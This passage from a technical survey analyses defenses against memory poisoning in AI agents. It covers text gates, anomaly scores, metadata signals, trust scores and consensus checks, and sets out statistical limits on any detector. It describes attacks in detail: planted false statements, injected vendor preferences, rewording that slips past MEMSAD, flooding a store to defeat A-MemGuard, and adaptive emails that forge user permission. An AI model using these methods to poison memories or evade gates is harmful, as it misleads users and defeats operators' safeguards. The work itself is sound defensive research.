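Karunanidhi then tested Aegis on entries that contain no commands. The test uses LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each about a chat history of roughly 50 sessions. Aegis stores each exchange as a separate entry. For each question it retrieves 15 entries, and a reader model answers from them or abstains. Storing these histories also gave a realistic measure of false alarms. The gate refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges (0.09%) because they contained strings that looked like passwords.

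For 120 of the questions, a language model received the question and its true answer, made up a plausible false answer, and wrote three short exchanges that assert it. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists. In the planted exchange, the user asks how many playlists there are and the assistant replies that there are 15. The exchange contains no instruction or suspicious string, and only the number is wrong.

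The 360 planted exchanges made up about 1.2% of all entries. Aegis refused none of them, even though they arrived with an untrusted label, which is supposed to make Aegis send an entry to the language model as well. The share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Three of the 15 retrieved entries were poisoned, and a poisoned entry ranked first for every question. The planted exchanges reused the questions' wording, so they matched the questions more closely than the genuine evidence did. Karunanidhi also tried ranking entries by the trustworthiness of their source at retrieval, with mixed results.

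The attack is simple because nobody tuned the text to pass the gate or rank highly, but it assumes that the attacker knows the questions in advance. Karunanidhi considers this realistic for an assistant with a known purpose, and it may be for an airline's booking agent. It is less plausible for a personal assistant that could be asked about anything, so the drop to 30.0% probably overstates the damage an attacker could do without knowing the questions. The gate's result doesn't depend on this assumption, because its input never included the questions.

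Karunanidhi tested only one memory system, with one embedding model and one reader, and had a commercial interest in that system, although the result was unfavorable to it. The attacker also never adapted to the defense. When Hossain and colleagues let an attacker search for wordings that their own trained gate would accept, attack success rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. An adaptive attacker would mainly worsen Aegis's results on commands, since plain false statements already pass.

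Pan and colleagues got similar results on other systems. In their tests, an agent distills records of past work into a short policy and then follows it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, false policies written directly into memory changed its decisions in 31.7% of cases, and policies based on fabricated records did so in 66.2%. The keyword filter flagged nothing, and a sanitizer modeled on the one by Sunil and colleagues left both rates unchanged. A language-model judge lowered them to 30.7% and 65.3%. The sanitizer and the judge both ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

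PromptArmor's 42.5% on weak-signal attacks is much higher than none out of 360, probably because the attackers planted different things. Many attacks in MPBench aim to steal credentials or skip a security check, which a capable model can recognize as risky even when the wording is calm, whereas a wrong number of playlists isn't risky in itself.

### Why a better text check may not help

Karunanidhi argues that the failure is a limit of content screening in general. The argument can be set out in four steps:

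1. A content check receives only the text of the candidate entry.
2. A false statement can have exactly the same text as a true one. "You have 15 playlists" is false for this user and true for someone else.
3. Given the same text, the check has no basis for treating the two cases differently.
4. To store the true statement and reject the false one, the gate therefore needs knowledge from outside the text.

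The argument doesn't cover every false statement. A language model judge has considerable outside knowledge, so it could reject an entry that gives the wrong capital of France. Some planted text may also be detectable by its style. In the playlist example, the assistant mentions a number the user hasn't given in that exchange, which is slightly odd, and a classifier might learn to detect this. But an attacker can avoid such clues by writing more carefully.

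For personal facts and preferences, the argument is hard to escape, because a model's general knowledge doesn't cover them.

### Can existing memory supply the missing knowledge?

The memory store already contains the true answer, so a gate could find the entry with 20 playlists and detect that the new one contradicts it. Karunanidhi argues that a gate able to detect the false answer would already have to know the true one, and then wouldn't need the memory, but the gate could look up the true answer in the memory. None of Aegis's four stages does this check, so its results on the 360 false statements don't show how well such a check would work.

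A contradiction check would probably have flagged many of them, but deciding what to do next is hard because the user may really have deleted five playlists. LongMemEval itself includes 78 questions about information that changes during the chat history, and a gate that refused every contradiction would make those questions harder to answer.

Hossain and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated users whose preferences sometimes really change. They compared three simple rules by how often the assistant's answers reflected a genuine change and how often they reflected a planted claim:

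| Rule | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favor the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Replace an old entry when a new one contradicts it | 81.5% | 34.8% |
| Accept updates only from the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% |

Each rule that let through fewer planted claims also missed more genuine changes. The paper's own system did better, with 83.5% and 11.5%, but it relies on the history of the interaction and can ask the user.

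A contradiction check also needs an existing entry to compare with the new one. If the user has never mentioned a travel agency, a planted preference for Acme contradicts nothing. Once that preference is in memory, the user's real preference conflicts with it, and a gate that protects existing entries would keep the planted one.

Agreement among entries does not show that they are genuine either. Pan and colleagues adapted a defense called A-MemGuard, which works out what each stored record implies for the current request and quarantines records that diverge from the consensus. It runs when the agent uses its memory, not when it writes to it. Against attacks that change only the order in which an agent processes genuine records, it cut the success rate from 56.8% to 21.4%. But in all four kinds of attack where it had several records to compare, it quarantined a larger share of records from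 clean histories than from poisoned ones, in one case 46.5% against 17.9%. Pan and colleagues suggest that genuine experience is often varied, while a poisoned history can be consistent.

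## Anomaly scores: flagging writes that are unusual

An anomaly score measures how far a write departs from a baseline of normal writes. A gate that uses one flags any write whose score exceeds a threshold. The gate needs no list of attack phrases and doesn't have to judge whether an entry is true, so in principle it could catch an attack nobody has seen before. But it can only work if attacks are unusual and most legitimate writes aren't.

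### Unusual writes and malicious writes

Suppose a user has talked with her assistant for a year about travel and taxes, then mentions that she has developed an allergy to penicillin. The new entry resembles nothing in memory, but it may be the most important thing the assistant ever stores about her. The planted line "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings" is malicious, but it is short, uses the assistant's usual wording, and concerns a subject she often raises.

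Some attacks are unusual as well as malicious. An attacker may need many near-identical entries to outnumber the genuine ones, or may use a computer to tune an entry until it matches a certain query better than a natural sentence would. Whether a score picks these out depends on the baseline, and each baseline also makes some honest writes stand out:

| Baseline | A write stands out if | An honest write that also stands out |
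|---|---|---|
| Past entries | it resembles nothing in memory | The first mention of a penicillin allergy |
| Past queries | it is unusually close to what the user asks about | A real preference on her favorite subject |
| One writer's habits | the writer normally behaves differently | A calendar agent importing a year of meetings at once |
| A batch of writes | several entries share a writer, a time and a session | Five facts from one chat about a trip |

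*The Price of Safety* names embedding similarity as a typical basis for anomaly scores. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a gate called MIVL that combines drift in meaning, command-like wording, timing, origin and contradictions into one weighted score.

Comparing a new entry with past entries, the most obvious baseline, can work badly. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested two such scores against three attacks. The first, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an entry's embedding lies from the center of the harmless entries, allowing for their spread. At its standard threshold, it flagged every planted entry but also 96.4% of the harmless ones. The second, the distance to the ten nearest harmless entries, separated planted from harmless entries barely better than chance for two of the attacks. Gowda attributes these results to how diverse memory entries are. If a memory holds shoe sizes,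 tax deadlines and the names of cousins, almost any new entry is far from most of the others.

### How MEMSAD scores a write

MEMSAD, Gowda's own method, uses past queries as the baseline, and it flags entries for being too close to them. Since the agent retrieves entries by their similarity to the user's query, an attacker has a motive to make a planted entry unusually close to the queries it targets. The method has four steps:

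1. The system keeps a rolling list H of recent queries.
2. It computes the embedding E(c) of a candidate entry c and compares it with the embedding of each query. The score is the highest cosine similarity: s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), taken over all queries q in H.
3. To calibrate, it computes the same score for a set of harmless entries, 50 in the main experiments, and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
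4. It rejects the candidate if s(c) > μ + kσ. Gowda mostly uses k = 2.

In an invented example, harmless entries score 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the threshold is 0.30 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.42. The user has recently asked for flights to Lisbon, a packing list and help with a tax form. The Acme entry has similarities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 to these queries, so it scores 0.55 and the gate rejects it. The penicillin entry's highest similarity is 0.15, so it passes.

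Both decisions look right if Acme planted the entry, but the gate would also reject it if the user had typed the preference herself, because the same words produce the same embedding. If she had recently asked only about her tax form, the entry would score 0.10 and pass, whoever wrote it.

### Why hiding from the gate costs retrieval rank

An attacker who knows about the gate might try to move an entry's embedding away from the user's queries. Gowda's main theorem says that this has a price. Let R be the similarity between the entry and its closest query, and let the detector's score D be any function g of R that always rises when R rises. Then

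∇D = g′(R) ∇R

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the embedding moves. Since g′(R) is positive, the two gradients point the same way. Any small movement that lowers the detection score therefore also lowers the similarity to the query, and the entry drops in the retrieval ranking. For the score defined above, D and R are the same number, so this follows almost immediately.

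But a lower rank doesn't always prevent retrieval. The agent fetches the few closest entries (five in Gowda's tests), so a mediocre match may still come first if memory contains little else on the subject.

Gowda also gives a certified guarantee that MEMSAD will catch any entry whose similarity to the victim's query exceeds that of the closest harmless reference entry by more than kσ + η, where η bounds the calibration error. The guarantee assumes that the victim's query is already in the history and is typical of it. An attacker who can fill the history with crafted queries can break this assumption.

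The proof also works only if some harmless entry already has a similarity to the query near the threshold. There may be no such entry when a preference is the first on its subject. In the example, suppose the closest harmless entry has a similarity of 0.10 to the flight query and a planted one has 0.40. The gap of 0.30 exceeds 2 × 0.06 plus a small calibration error, so the stated condition holds. But the gate still admits the planted entry, because 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.42, and that entry would rank first when the user asks about flights.

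The version Gowda tested is further from the theorem. It averages the closest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent queries, to catch entries that are moderately close to many of them. Gowda argues that lowering this combined score still lowers R, provided the two gradients are not too opposed. This doesn't follow, because unless the gradients are exactly parallel, some movements lower one quantity and raise the other.

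The theorem also does not cover rewording, because it concerns smooth movements of an embedding, whereas an attacker edits words. A rewording that preserves the meaning can bring an entry under the threshold while the entry is still retrieved. Gowda reports that 80% to 100% of reworded entries evaded MEMSAD, with no loss in retrieval. It is unclear how much the rewording itself contributed. Similarities fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so rewording could mainly help entries that were already near the threshold, and others may have passed in their original wording. In another test in the same paper, MEMSAD still caught 80% of the reworded MINJA entries.

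### What MEMSAD caught

The main test used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries and 5 to 15 planted ones per attack. AgentPoison requires write access to the memory and a trigger phrase that must appear in the later query. MINJA works through ordinary queries, and InjecMEM needs only one interaction with the agent.

| Check | Recall: AgentPoison | Recall: MINJA | Recall: InjecMEM | False positive rate |
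|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pattern rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Similarity to 16 fixed probe queries | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD, k = 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

MEMSAD's recall on AgentPoison rose from 0% to 100% when the query history contained the attacker's trigger phrase. A defender would rarely have such a history in time, because the phrase normally appears in queries only once the attacker starts to exploit the entry, which is already in memory by then.

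The threshold also matters, and any threshold will misclassify some entries if the scores of planted and harmless entries overlap. In a smaller memory of 200 entries, setting k = 1 caught 80% of InjecMEM's entries with a false positive rate of 10%, while k = 3 caught none and raised no false alarms.

The number of false alarms in a real system is harder to estimate. If scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless entries would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, but Gowda observed none in the main test. In a separate calibration test, the false positive rate was 9.0% or 13.8% even with queries from the right subject area, 37% when only half of the queries fitted the subject, and 95.4% with random queries. In a month with 9,900 legitimate writes, a rate of 13.8% means about 1,370 false alarms. A developer would have to calibrate the gate on each user's real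 queries, and probably recalibrate it when the user's interests change.

The composite rejects an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe check flags it, and its perfect scores depend on the watermark. The system adds a statistical pattern in word choice to every legitimate entry, and the composite rejects entries that lack it. Watermarking requires control over everything that enters memory. It can stop entries that someone inserts into the store from outside, but if the agent writes down the attacker's claim, the system watermarks that entry too.

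Gowda acknowledges that MINJA evades the watermark in this way when an agent stores its interactions automatically, and attributes the composite's perfect result against MINJA to MEMSAD. But MEMSAD caught only 40% of MINJA's entries in the same test. Without the watermark, MEMSAD and the probe check together could catch at most 47% of MINJA's entries and 80% of InjecMEM's.

Two further results make it doubtful that the recall figures carry over to planted preferences. GPT-4o-mini, asked only to judge the text, perfectly separated Gowda's planted entries from the harmless ones because the planted ones contained obvious commands. The attacks also did poorly in Mem0, where a language model rewords each entry before storing it. AgentPoison's planted entries were retrieved for every query with a plain store and for none with Mem0, because the rewording removed specially tuned text that a plain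 statement about Acme wouldn't contain.

### Shared writers, bursts and sessions

A batch of coordinated writes can leave traces in metadata, whatever the text says. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use three of them. MemShield runs at retrieval, on the handful of entries that the agent has just fetched, and calculates:

- **Burst:** the share of all pairs of entries whose writing times are close together.
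- **Writer overlap:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session.

MemShield combines these numbers into one score with a weighted formula and flags the batch if its score exceeds that of 95% of clean batches. Otherwise, a language model judges the entries one by one. The first row of the next table is an example from Deshmukh and colleagues, in which an attacker stores three paraphrases of a false answer within four seconds. The other rows are invented examples for a personal assistant that writes all its memory entries itself.

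| Four retrieved entries | Burst | Writer overlap | Context overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted entries and one legitimate one from another writer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Four true facts from one chat about a trip | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| One planted preference and three true facts, each from a different day | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four true facts, each from a different day | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

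The method works very well on coordinated attacks. Across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the metadata signals alone reached an average recall of 99%, compared with 38% for the language-model judge. The full system flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average. Recall fell to 93% when three of the retrieved entries were planted and to 73% when only two were. It also fell when attackers adapted, to 87% if they spread out the timing, 73% if they varied the writer, and 47% if they disguised all three signals.

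The false positive rate could be much higher in a personal memory. The second row shows that one legitimate conversation about a trip can produce stronger signals than the attack, because the same assistant stores several related facts within minutes. A developer could recalibrate the signals for this, but they would then separate attacks from legitimate conversations less well. The signals work better in a memory that many people or agents share, where related entries usually come from different writers at different times.

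A single planted preference leaves no burst. All three signals compare entries with one another, so the planted preference in the third row produces the same numbers as a true fact would in its place. Deshmukh and colleagues say that single-entry attacks are out of scope. An attacker needs many entries mainly to compete with genuine ones. If the user has never named a travel agency, one entry may be enough, and one click on a link like those Microsoft found can create it.

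A provider that can see many users' memories might notice the same preference for Acme appearing in thousands of them in one week. Comparing across users would use a different baseline from MemShield's, and a successful product launch could produce a similar pattern.

### Trust scores for writers

A gate can also track each writer's history. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system shared by several agents, each with a trust score between 0 and 1. Consistent writes raise the score by up to 0.01, while contradictory writes lower it by up to 0.02, sudden bursts by up to 0.025 and flagged content by up to 0.03. These adjustments shrink as an agent's history grows. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

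In simulations with ten agents and 200 operations each, the honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95 and a persistent poisoner with 0.05. A sleeper, which behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to inject false content, ended at 0.25, low enough for the system to block it.

These are the scores after many malicious writes. Under the paper's update rule, an agent that starts with full trust could make more than 40 contradictory writes in a row before the system blocked it. The simulations used a different formula with a lower starting score, so the exact number may differ. The score also depends on other checks to identify writes that are contradictory or worth flagging. A single planted preference that contradicts nothing might count as a consistent write and raise the agent's score.

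Trust scores can help against a rogue agent in a shared memory, but they do little when an honest agent passes on an attacker's claim. When an assistant reads Acme's web page and stores the preference, the system lists the assistant as the writer, and the assistant has an excellent record.

Roy and Basu propose MemSentry, a gate that assigns trust by type of source instead of past behavior. It quarantines everything from unverified outside sources, so it is certain to achieve the 100% detection of external attacks that they report. It accepts writes from verified insiders in categories that look harmless, including preferences, and sends riskier ones to a human. If the assistant stores the Acme preference under a verified employee's account, MemSentry would probably accept it.

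Trust mechanisms can also fail without anyone noticing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* that a later feature, separate from the rule that blocks writes, was meant to make the system forget entries from less trusted sources sooner but had never had any effect. The code ran for every fact but looked for the trust data in the wrong table.

### Comparing an entry with related memories

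A-MemGuard looks for anomalies in what a memory leads the agent to do. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible until a phishing email arrives. When the agent receives a request, the system retrieves several related memories, four by default, and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and discards memories whose chains differ too much from the rest. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before later actions. In Pan and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of A-MemGuard quarantined many clean records.

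On hospital records, this reduced AgentPoison's success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The full attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. The gains were smaller on a question-answering task, where success in one configuration fell only from 48% to 43%. The success rate of a MINJA-style attack fell from about 66% to about 25%. Comparing eight memories instead of two reduced the full attack's success rate on hospital records from 42% to 4%.

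A-MemGuard runs at retrieval, so it can catch entries that are harmless in most situations, but it assumes that most retrieved memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by flooding the store with consistent forged entries until they form the consensus.

A-MemGuard also needs related memories for comparison. A single record gives it no consensus to compute, so Pan and colleagues had their version skip the check. The first recorded preference for a travel agency raises a similar problem even when the agent retrieves several entries. The others may say that the user likes aisle seats and vegetarian meals, which has no bearing on her choice of agency. A-MemGuard might accept the Acme entry because nothing conflicts with it, or discard it because no other memory leads to Acme. Either way, it would treat a real preference for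 Acme the same as a planted one.

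## Why a gate cannot separate writes that give it the same evidence

Text checks and anomaly scores both have trouble with the planted line "User prefers Acme Travel for bookings", because a user who really prefers Acme can produce exactly the same line. A short argument from probability shows that every possible gate has this problem, and it also sets a limit on how well any gate can do when planted and real writes look similar but not identical.

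### Same evidence, same decision

Let x be everything the gate receives about a write, which may be only the text or may also include the conversation, the sender and the contents of memory. The gate flags the write with probability g(x). For a gate with fixed rules, g(x) is always 0 or 1. For a language-model judge that sometimes gives different answers for the same x, it can lie in between.

Malicious writes produce each possible x with probability P(x), and legitimate writes produce it with probability Q(x). Summing over all possible x gives

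recall = Σ g(x) P(x)

false positive rate = Σ g(x) Q(x)

If P and Q are the same distribution, the two sums are equal, so recall equals the false positive rate. A gate that catches 90% of planted preferences also flags 90% of real ones, and reducing the false positive rate to 1% reduces recall to 1%. Precision equals the base rate, so a flagged write is no more likely to be malicious than any other. A larger model or more training would change g, but the two sums would still be equal.

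*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a version of this for a single pair of situations. The theorem concerns an agent deciding whether to take an action, such as sending an email, but the same reasoning applies to storing an entry. Suppose storing the Acme entry is right in one situation and wrong in another, and an attacker can make the second produce the same evidence as the first. A gate must then store the entry with the same probability p in both. It accepts the planted entry with probability p and rejects the real one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1, even if the gate decides by coin flip, which makes each of them 50%.

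In this model, the evidence includes the interaction history, tool outputs and the results of any verification, so the theorem also covers gates that do much more than read text. But as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the gate can verify and what the attacker can control.

### The total variation bound

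In practice P and Q usually differ somewhat. The total variation distance measures by how much. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E

Here an event is any set of possible observations. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

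For a gate with fixed rules, let E be the set of observations that it flags. Its recall is P(E) and its false positive rate is Q(E), so the difference between them can't exceed TV(P, Q). For a gate that decides partly at random, the difference is Σ g(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]. This sum is largest when g(x) is 1 wherever P(x) exceeds Q(x) and 0 everywhere else, which is again a gate with fixed rules. So for every gate,

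recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Take an invented gate that can only sort entries into three groups:

| What the entry contains | Share of malicious writes | Share of legitimate writes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to the agent | 25% | 1% | +24 points |
| A recommendation of a company | 35% | 9% | +26 points |
| Any other fact or preference | 40% | 90% | −50 points |

The total variation distance is 0.24 + 0.26 = 0.50, so no rule based on these three groups can have a recall more than 50 points above its false positive rate. A gate that flags commands and recommendations reaches this limit, with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate. A gate that flags only commands has 25% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a gap of 24 points.

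*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states the same bound in terms of errors, showing that the false positive rate and the false negative rate add up to at least 1 − TV, or at least 50% in the example.

The bound is older than the research on agent memory. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the total variation (TV) between AI-written and human text to limit how well any detector can tell them apart. They bounded the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no detector can exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. They note that this holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to planted and real preferences.

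The distance is much harder to determine for real memory writes. The gap a detector achieves is only a lower bound on the distance between P and Q, so a small gap may just mean the detector is bad. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act. The classifiers' AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to chance. A check built to recognize claims of prior approval could probably have told many of the emails apart, but no check could determine from the email alone whether the claim was true.

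Likewise, the 360 false statements that got past Karunanidhi's pipeline don't by themselves show that every text check would miss them.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Many gates reduce the evidence to a single score and flag a write if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose legitimate writes have normally distributed scores with mean μ₀, and malicious writes have normally distributed scores with a higher mean μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ. The separation between the two curves is

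ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

If the threshold lies halfway between the means, it is ρ/2 standard deviations from each. A legitimate write scores above it with probability Φ(−ρ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By symmetry, a malicious write scores below it with the same probability. For ρ = 1, both error rates are Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

| Separation ρ | Each error rate, Φ(−ρ/2) | Recall at the halfway threshold | Total variation distance | Recall if the false positive rate is 1% |
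|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.87 | 75% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.38 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 1.7% |

The halfway threshold gives the largest possible gap between recall and the false positive rate. A developer can choose a higher threshold to reduce false positives, but this also lowers recall, as the last column shows. At ρ = 0.2, a gate with a 1% false positive rate catches fewer than one in fifty malicious writes.

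Gowda proves that, under the same assumptions, the error Φ(−ρ/2) remains no matter how many harmless entries a developer uses for calibration. More entries only help place the threshold more accurately. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how any particular gate would perform.

### When poisoned writes are rare

Even a gate whose evidence separates poisoned writes from legitimate ones well can raise mostly false alarms when poisoned writes are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 writes are poisoned, and a gate has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a gap of 89 points. It flags 9 of the 10 poisoned writes and about 1,000 of the 99,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

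Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds that a flagged write is malicious = odds before the check × recall / false positive rate

In the example, the odds that a write is malicious are 10 to 99,990 before the check. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, which isn't nearly enough to make an attack likely. If malicious and legitimate writes produce the same evidence, recall equals the false positive rate, and a flag doesn't change the odds.

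Improving recall would hardly help, because even perfect recall would add only one true alarm. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that the person handling the alarms would soon ignore them all. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario required.

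If a write gate rejects entries automatically, nobody has to read its alarms, but the user in the example would lose about 1,000 real memories to keep out 9 poisoned ones. The true base rate could be very different from 10 in 100,000, and it is probably much higher for someone an attacker has targeted.

### Varying the threshold of a language-model judge

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck measured this trade-off for a language-model judge. The judge scored each memory item from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an item. The test used three models, with 81 attack episodes and 27 legitimate ones. In the attacks, the planted content had passed through a step that hid its untrusted origin, such as summarization by the agent.

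| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 5 | 3 (3.7%) | 9 (33.3%) |
| 20 | 15 (18.5%) | 23 (85.2%) |
| 50 | 18 (22.2%) | 24 (88.9%) |
| 75 | 21 (25.9%) | 27 (100%) |
| 100 | 45 (55.6%) | 27 (100%) |

At a threshold of 75, the judge allowed every legitimate action, but 25.9% of attacks succeeded. The only threshold that stopped every attack was 0, which also blocked every legitimate action. Louck's own defense, which relies on an entry's origin, stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action.

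Louck concludes that no threshold separates the two groups because both read as benign. The table shows that no threshold separates them completely, but lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 prevented 24 of 45 successful attacks without blocking any legitimate action. This is what one would expect if the distributions of the judge's scores for the two groups overlapped heavily but weren't identical.

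The 100% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 27 legitimate episodes. A judge that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate actions would have about a one in four chance of blocking none of the 27. The judge also scored items already in memory, before the agent acted on them. A write gate that received the same text would face the same overlap, though it might also receive the original conversation.

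### Sharma's impossibility theorem

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a more ambitious result. It says that a certain kind of filter can never guarantee protection against memory poisoning. The guarantee in question, a certificate, is an upper limit below 100% on the probability that an attack succeeds, whatever the attacker writes. The theorem has five premises:

1. **The filter is deterministic.** It always makes the same decision about the same entry and query.
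2. **It uses only content.** It has the text of the entry and the user's query, but no record of who wrote the entry.
3. **It runs at retrieval.** It decides whether an entry already in memory may enter the model's context.
4. **The attacker is adaptive and has unlimited resources.** The proof also assumes that the attacker knows the query to target.
5. **Fluent text is dense in embedding space.** For any query and any similarity threshold, some fluent text is at least that similar to the query.

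The conclusion is that some malicious entry always gets through, so no certificate is possible. In the proof, the attacker writes a long, fluent text on the query's topic and adds a false claim. The claim is a small part of the text, so it barely changes the embedding, and the entry stays close enough to the query to pass any similarity threshold.

The fifth premise is plausible for retrieval, since an attacker can reuse the words of the expected question. But it doesn't cover what a language-model judge would conclude from reading the entry. The judge could find the entry relevant and still reject its claim. The proof therefore works for filters that compare similarity with a threshold, but it doesn't establish the result for judges that assess meaning.

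The theorem as stated also has a counterexample. A filter that rejects everything is deterministic, uses only content, and admits no malicious entries. To exclude this case, the theorem must also assume that the filter admits some useful entries.

That premise allows a different proof, which reuses the argument from identical evidence. Suppose the filter has to admit "Expenses up to $10,000 need no approval" at a company where this is true. An attacker can plant the same sentence at a company where the limit is $5,000. If the query is also the same, the filter must admit the sentence there too. This proof needs no assumption about embeddings, and it covers judges that assess meaning, provided they know nothing else about either company's rules.

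The theorem concerns filters at retrieval, but its conclusion would also apply to write gates that use only the text of the entry. Such a gate is equivalent to a retrieval filter that ignores the query, so it can't do better than the best filter that uses the query. The conclusion wouldn't apply to a gate that also uses information about who sent the message or which web page the agent had just read.

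Sharma infers that memory systems need a record of origin made at the time of writing. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out one class of filter and leaves several alternatives, such as asking the user. Sharma's own defense combines signatures on entries with a method that doesn't judge the entries' content. The method retrieves 20 entries, draws 5 of them at random and has the model answer from those 5. It does this five times in total. A judge then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system adopts the most common verdict. If one of the 20 entries is malicious, the probability that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%. In 450 trials, 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

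This limits the damage from a single planted entry, but it can't tell a planted preference from a real one. If the user has mentioned her preference for Acme only once, the entry recording it also appears in a majority of the draws only 10.4% of the time. Sharma found that correct answers to harmless questions about company policy fell only from 90% to 85%, but a preference recorded in a single entry could fare much worse.

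Sharma also tested a filter that combined keywords, a measure of how predictable the text is, and an anomaly check. In all 15 scenarios, policy text written to get past such filters got past this one, and the attack succeeded. Sharma describes this as confirming the theorem, but it shows only that these particular checks fail, and none of them was a language-model judge.

### Real attackers make mistakes

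These results all describe what an attacker could do, and many real attackers do much less. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found all contained telltale phrases, and Karunanidhi's full pipeline caught most indirect injections. In another of Louck's experiments, 43% of blatant attacks and 36% of disguised ones succeeded without a judge. Adding a judge running on Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack with no loss of usefulness, but the same kind of judge on GPT-5 Chat flagged nothing.

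So P and Q clearly differ for many attacks, and a gate can exploit the difference. But a gate's recall depends on which attackers it faces. Suppose 80% of planted preferences are careless and a gate catches 90% of those. The other 20% copy the wording of real preferences exactly, so the gate catches them only at its false positive rate of 1%. Overall recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 72%. If half of the careless attackers start copying real preferences, recall falls to about 37%, although the gate hasn't changed.

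A defense that stops nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against an attacker that adapts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one language model write emails to get an email assistant to send a message without the user's permission. In 150 scenarios, fixed emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. When the attacking model could revise its emails after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by making the permission appear to come from the user. The test measured whether the assistant sent a message, not whether it stored a memory, and the attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions.

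Preferences are also easier to imitate than most other text. Sadasivan and colleagues had to paraphrase watermarked AI-written articles repeatedly to cut their detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker imitating a stored preference only has to write one ordinary sentence.

A gate that stops careless attacks is still worth having, particularly against companies that put the same link on thousands of pages without tailoring it to each assistant. But its recall on last month's attacks may poorly predict its recall against an attacker who knows how it works.

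### Better evidence can raise the limit

The bound depends on what x contains. Adding evidence cannot lower the total variation distance, because a gate can ignore the addition. Nor can the distance be raised by processing the evidence, for example into a summary or an embedding, because a gate that receives the original could do the same processing itself. A gate that receives only a memory manager's rewording of a conversation therefore has no higher limit than one that receives the original, and its limit may be much lower.

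If a gate receives only the Acme sentence, and planted and real versions are identical, the distance is 0. Suppose the gate can also check whether the user herself mentioned Acme, and that she did so for 80% of real preferences but only 5% of planted ones. Flagging every entry for which she didn't mention Acme gives 95% recall and a 20% false positive rate, so the distance is now 0.75. But if attackers get users to click links or paste text that mentions Acme, the 5% might rise to 60%, which would reduce recall to 40% and the distance to 0.20. The added evidence helps only to the extent that attackers can't produce it.

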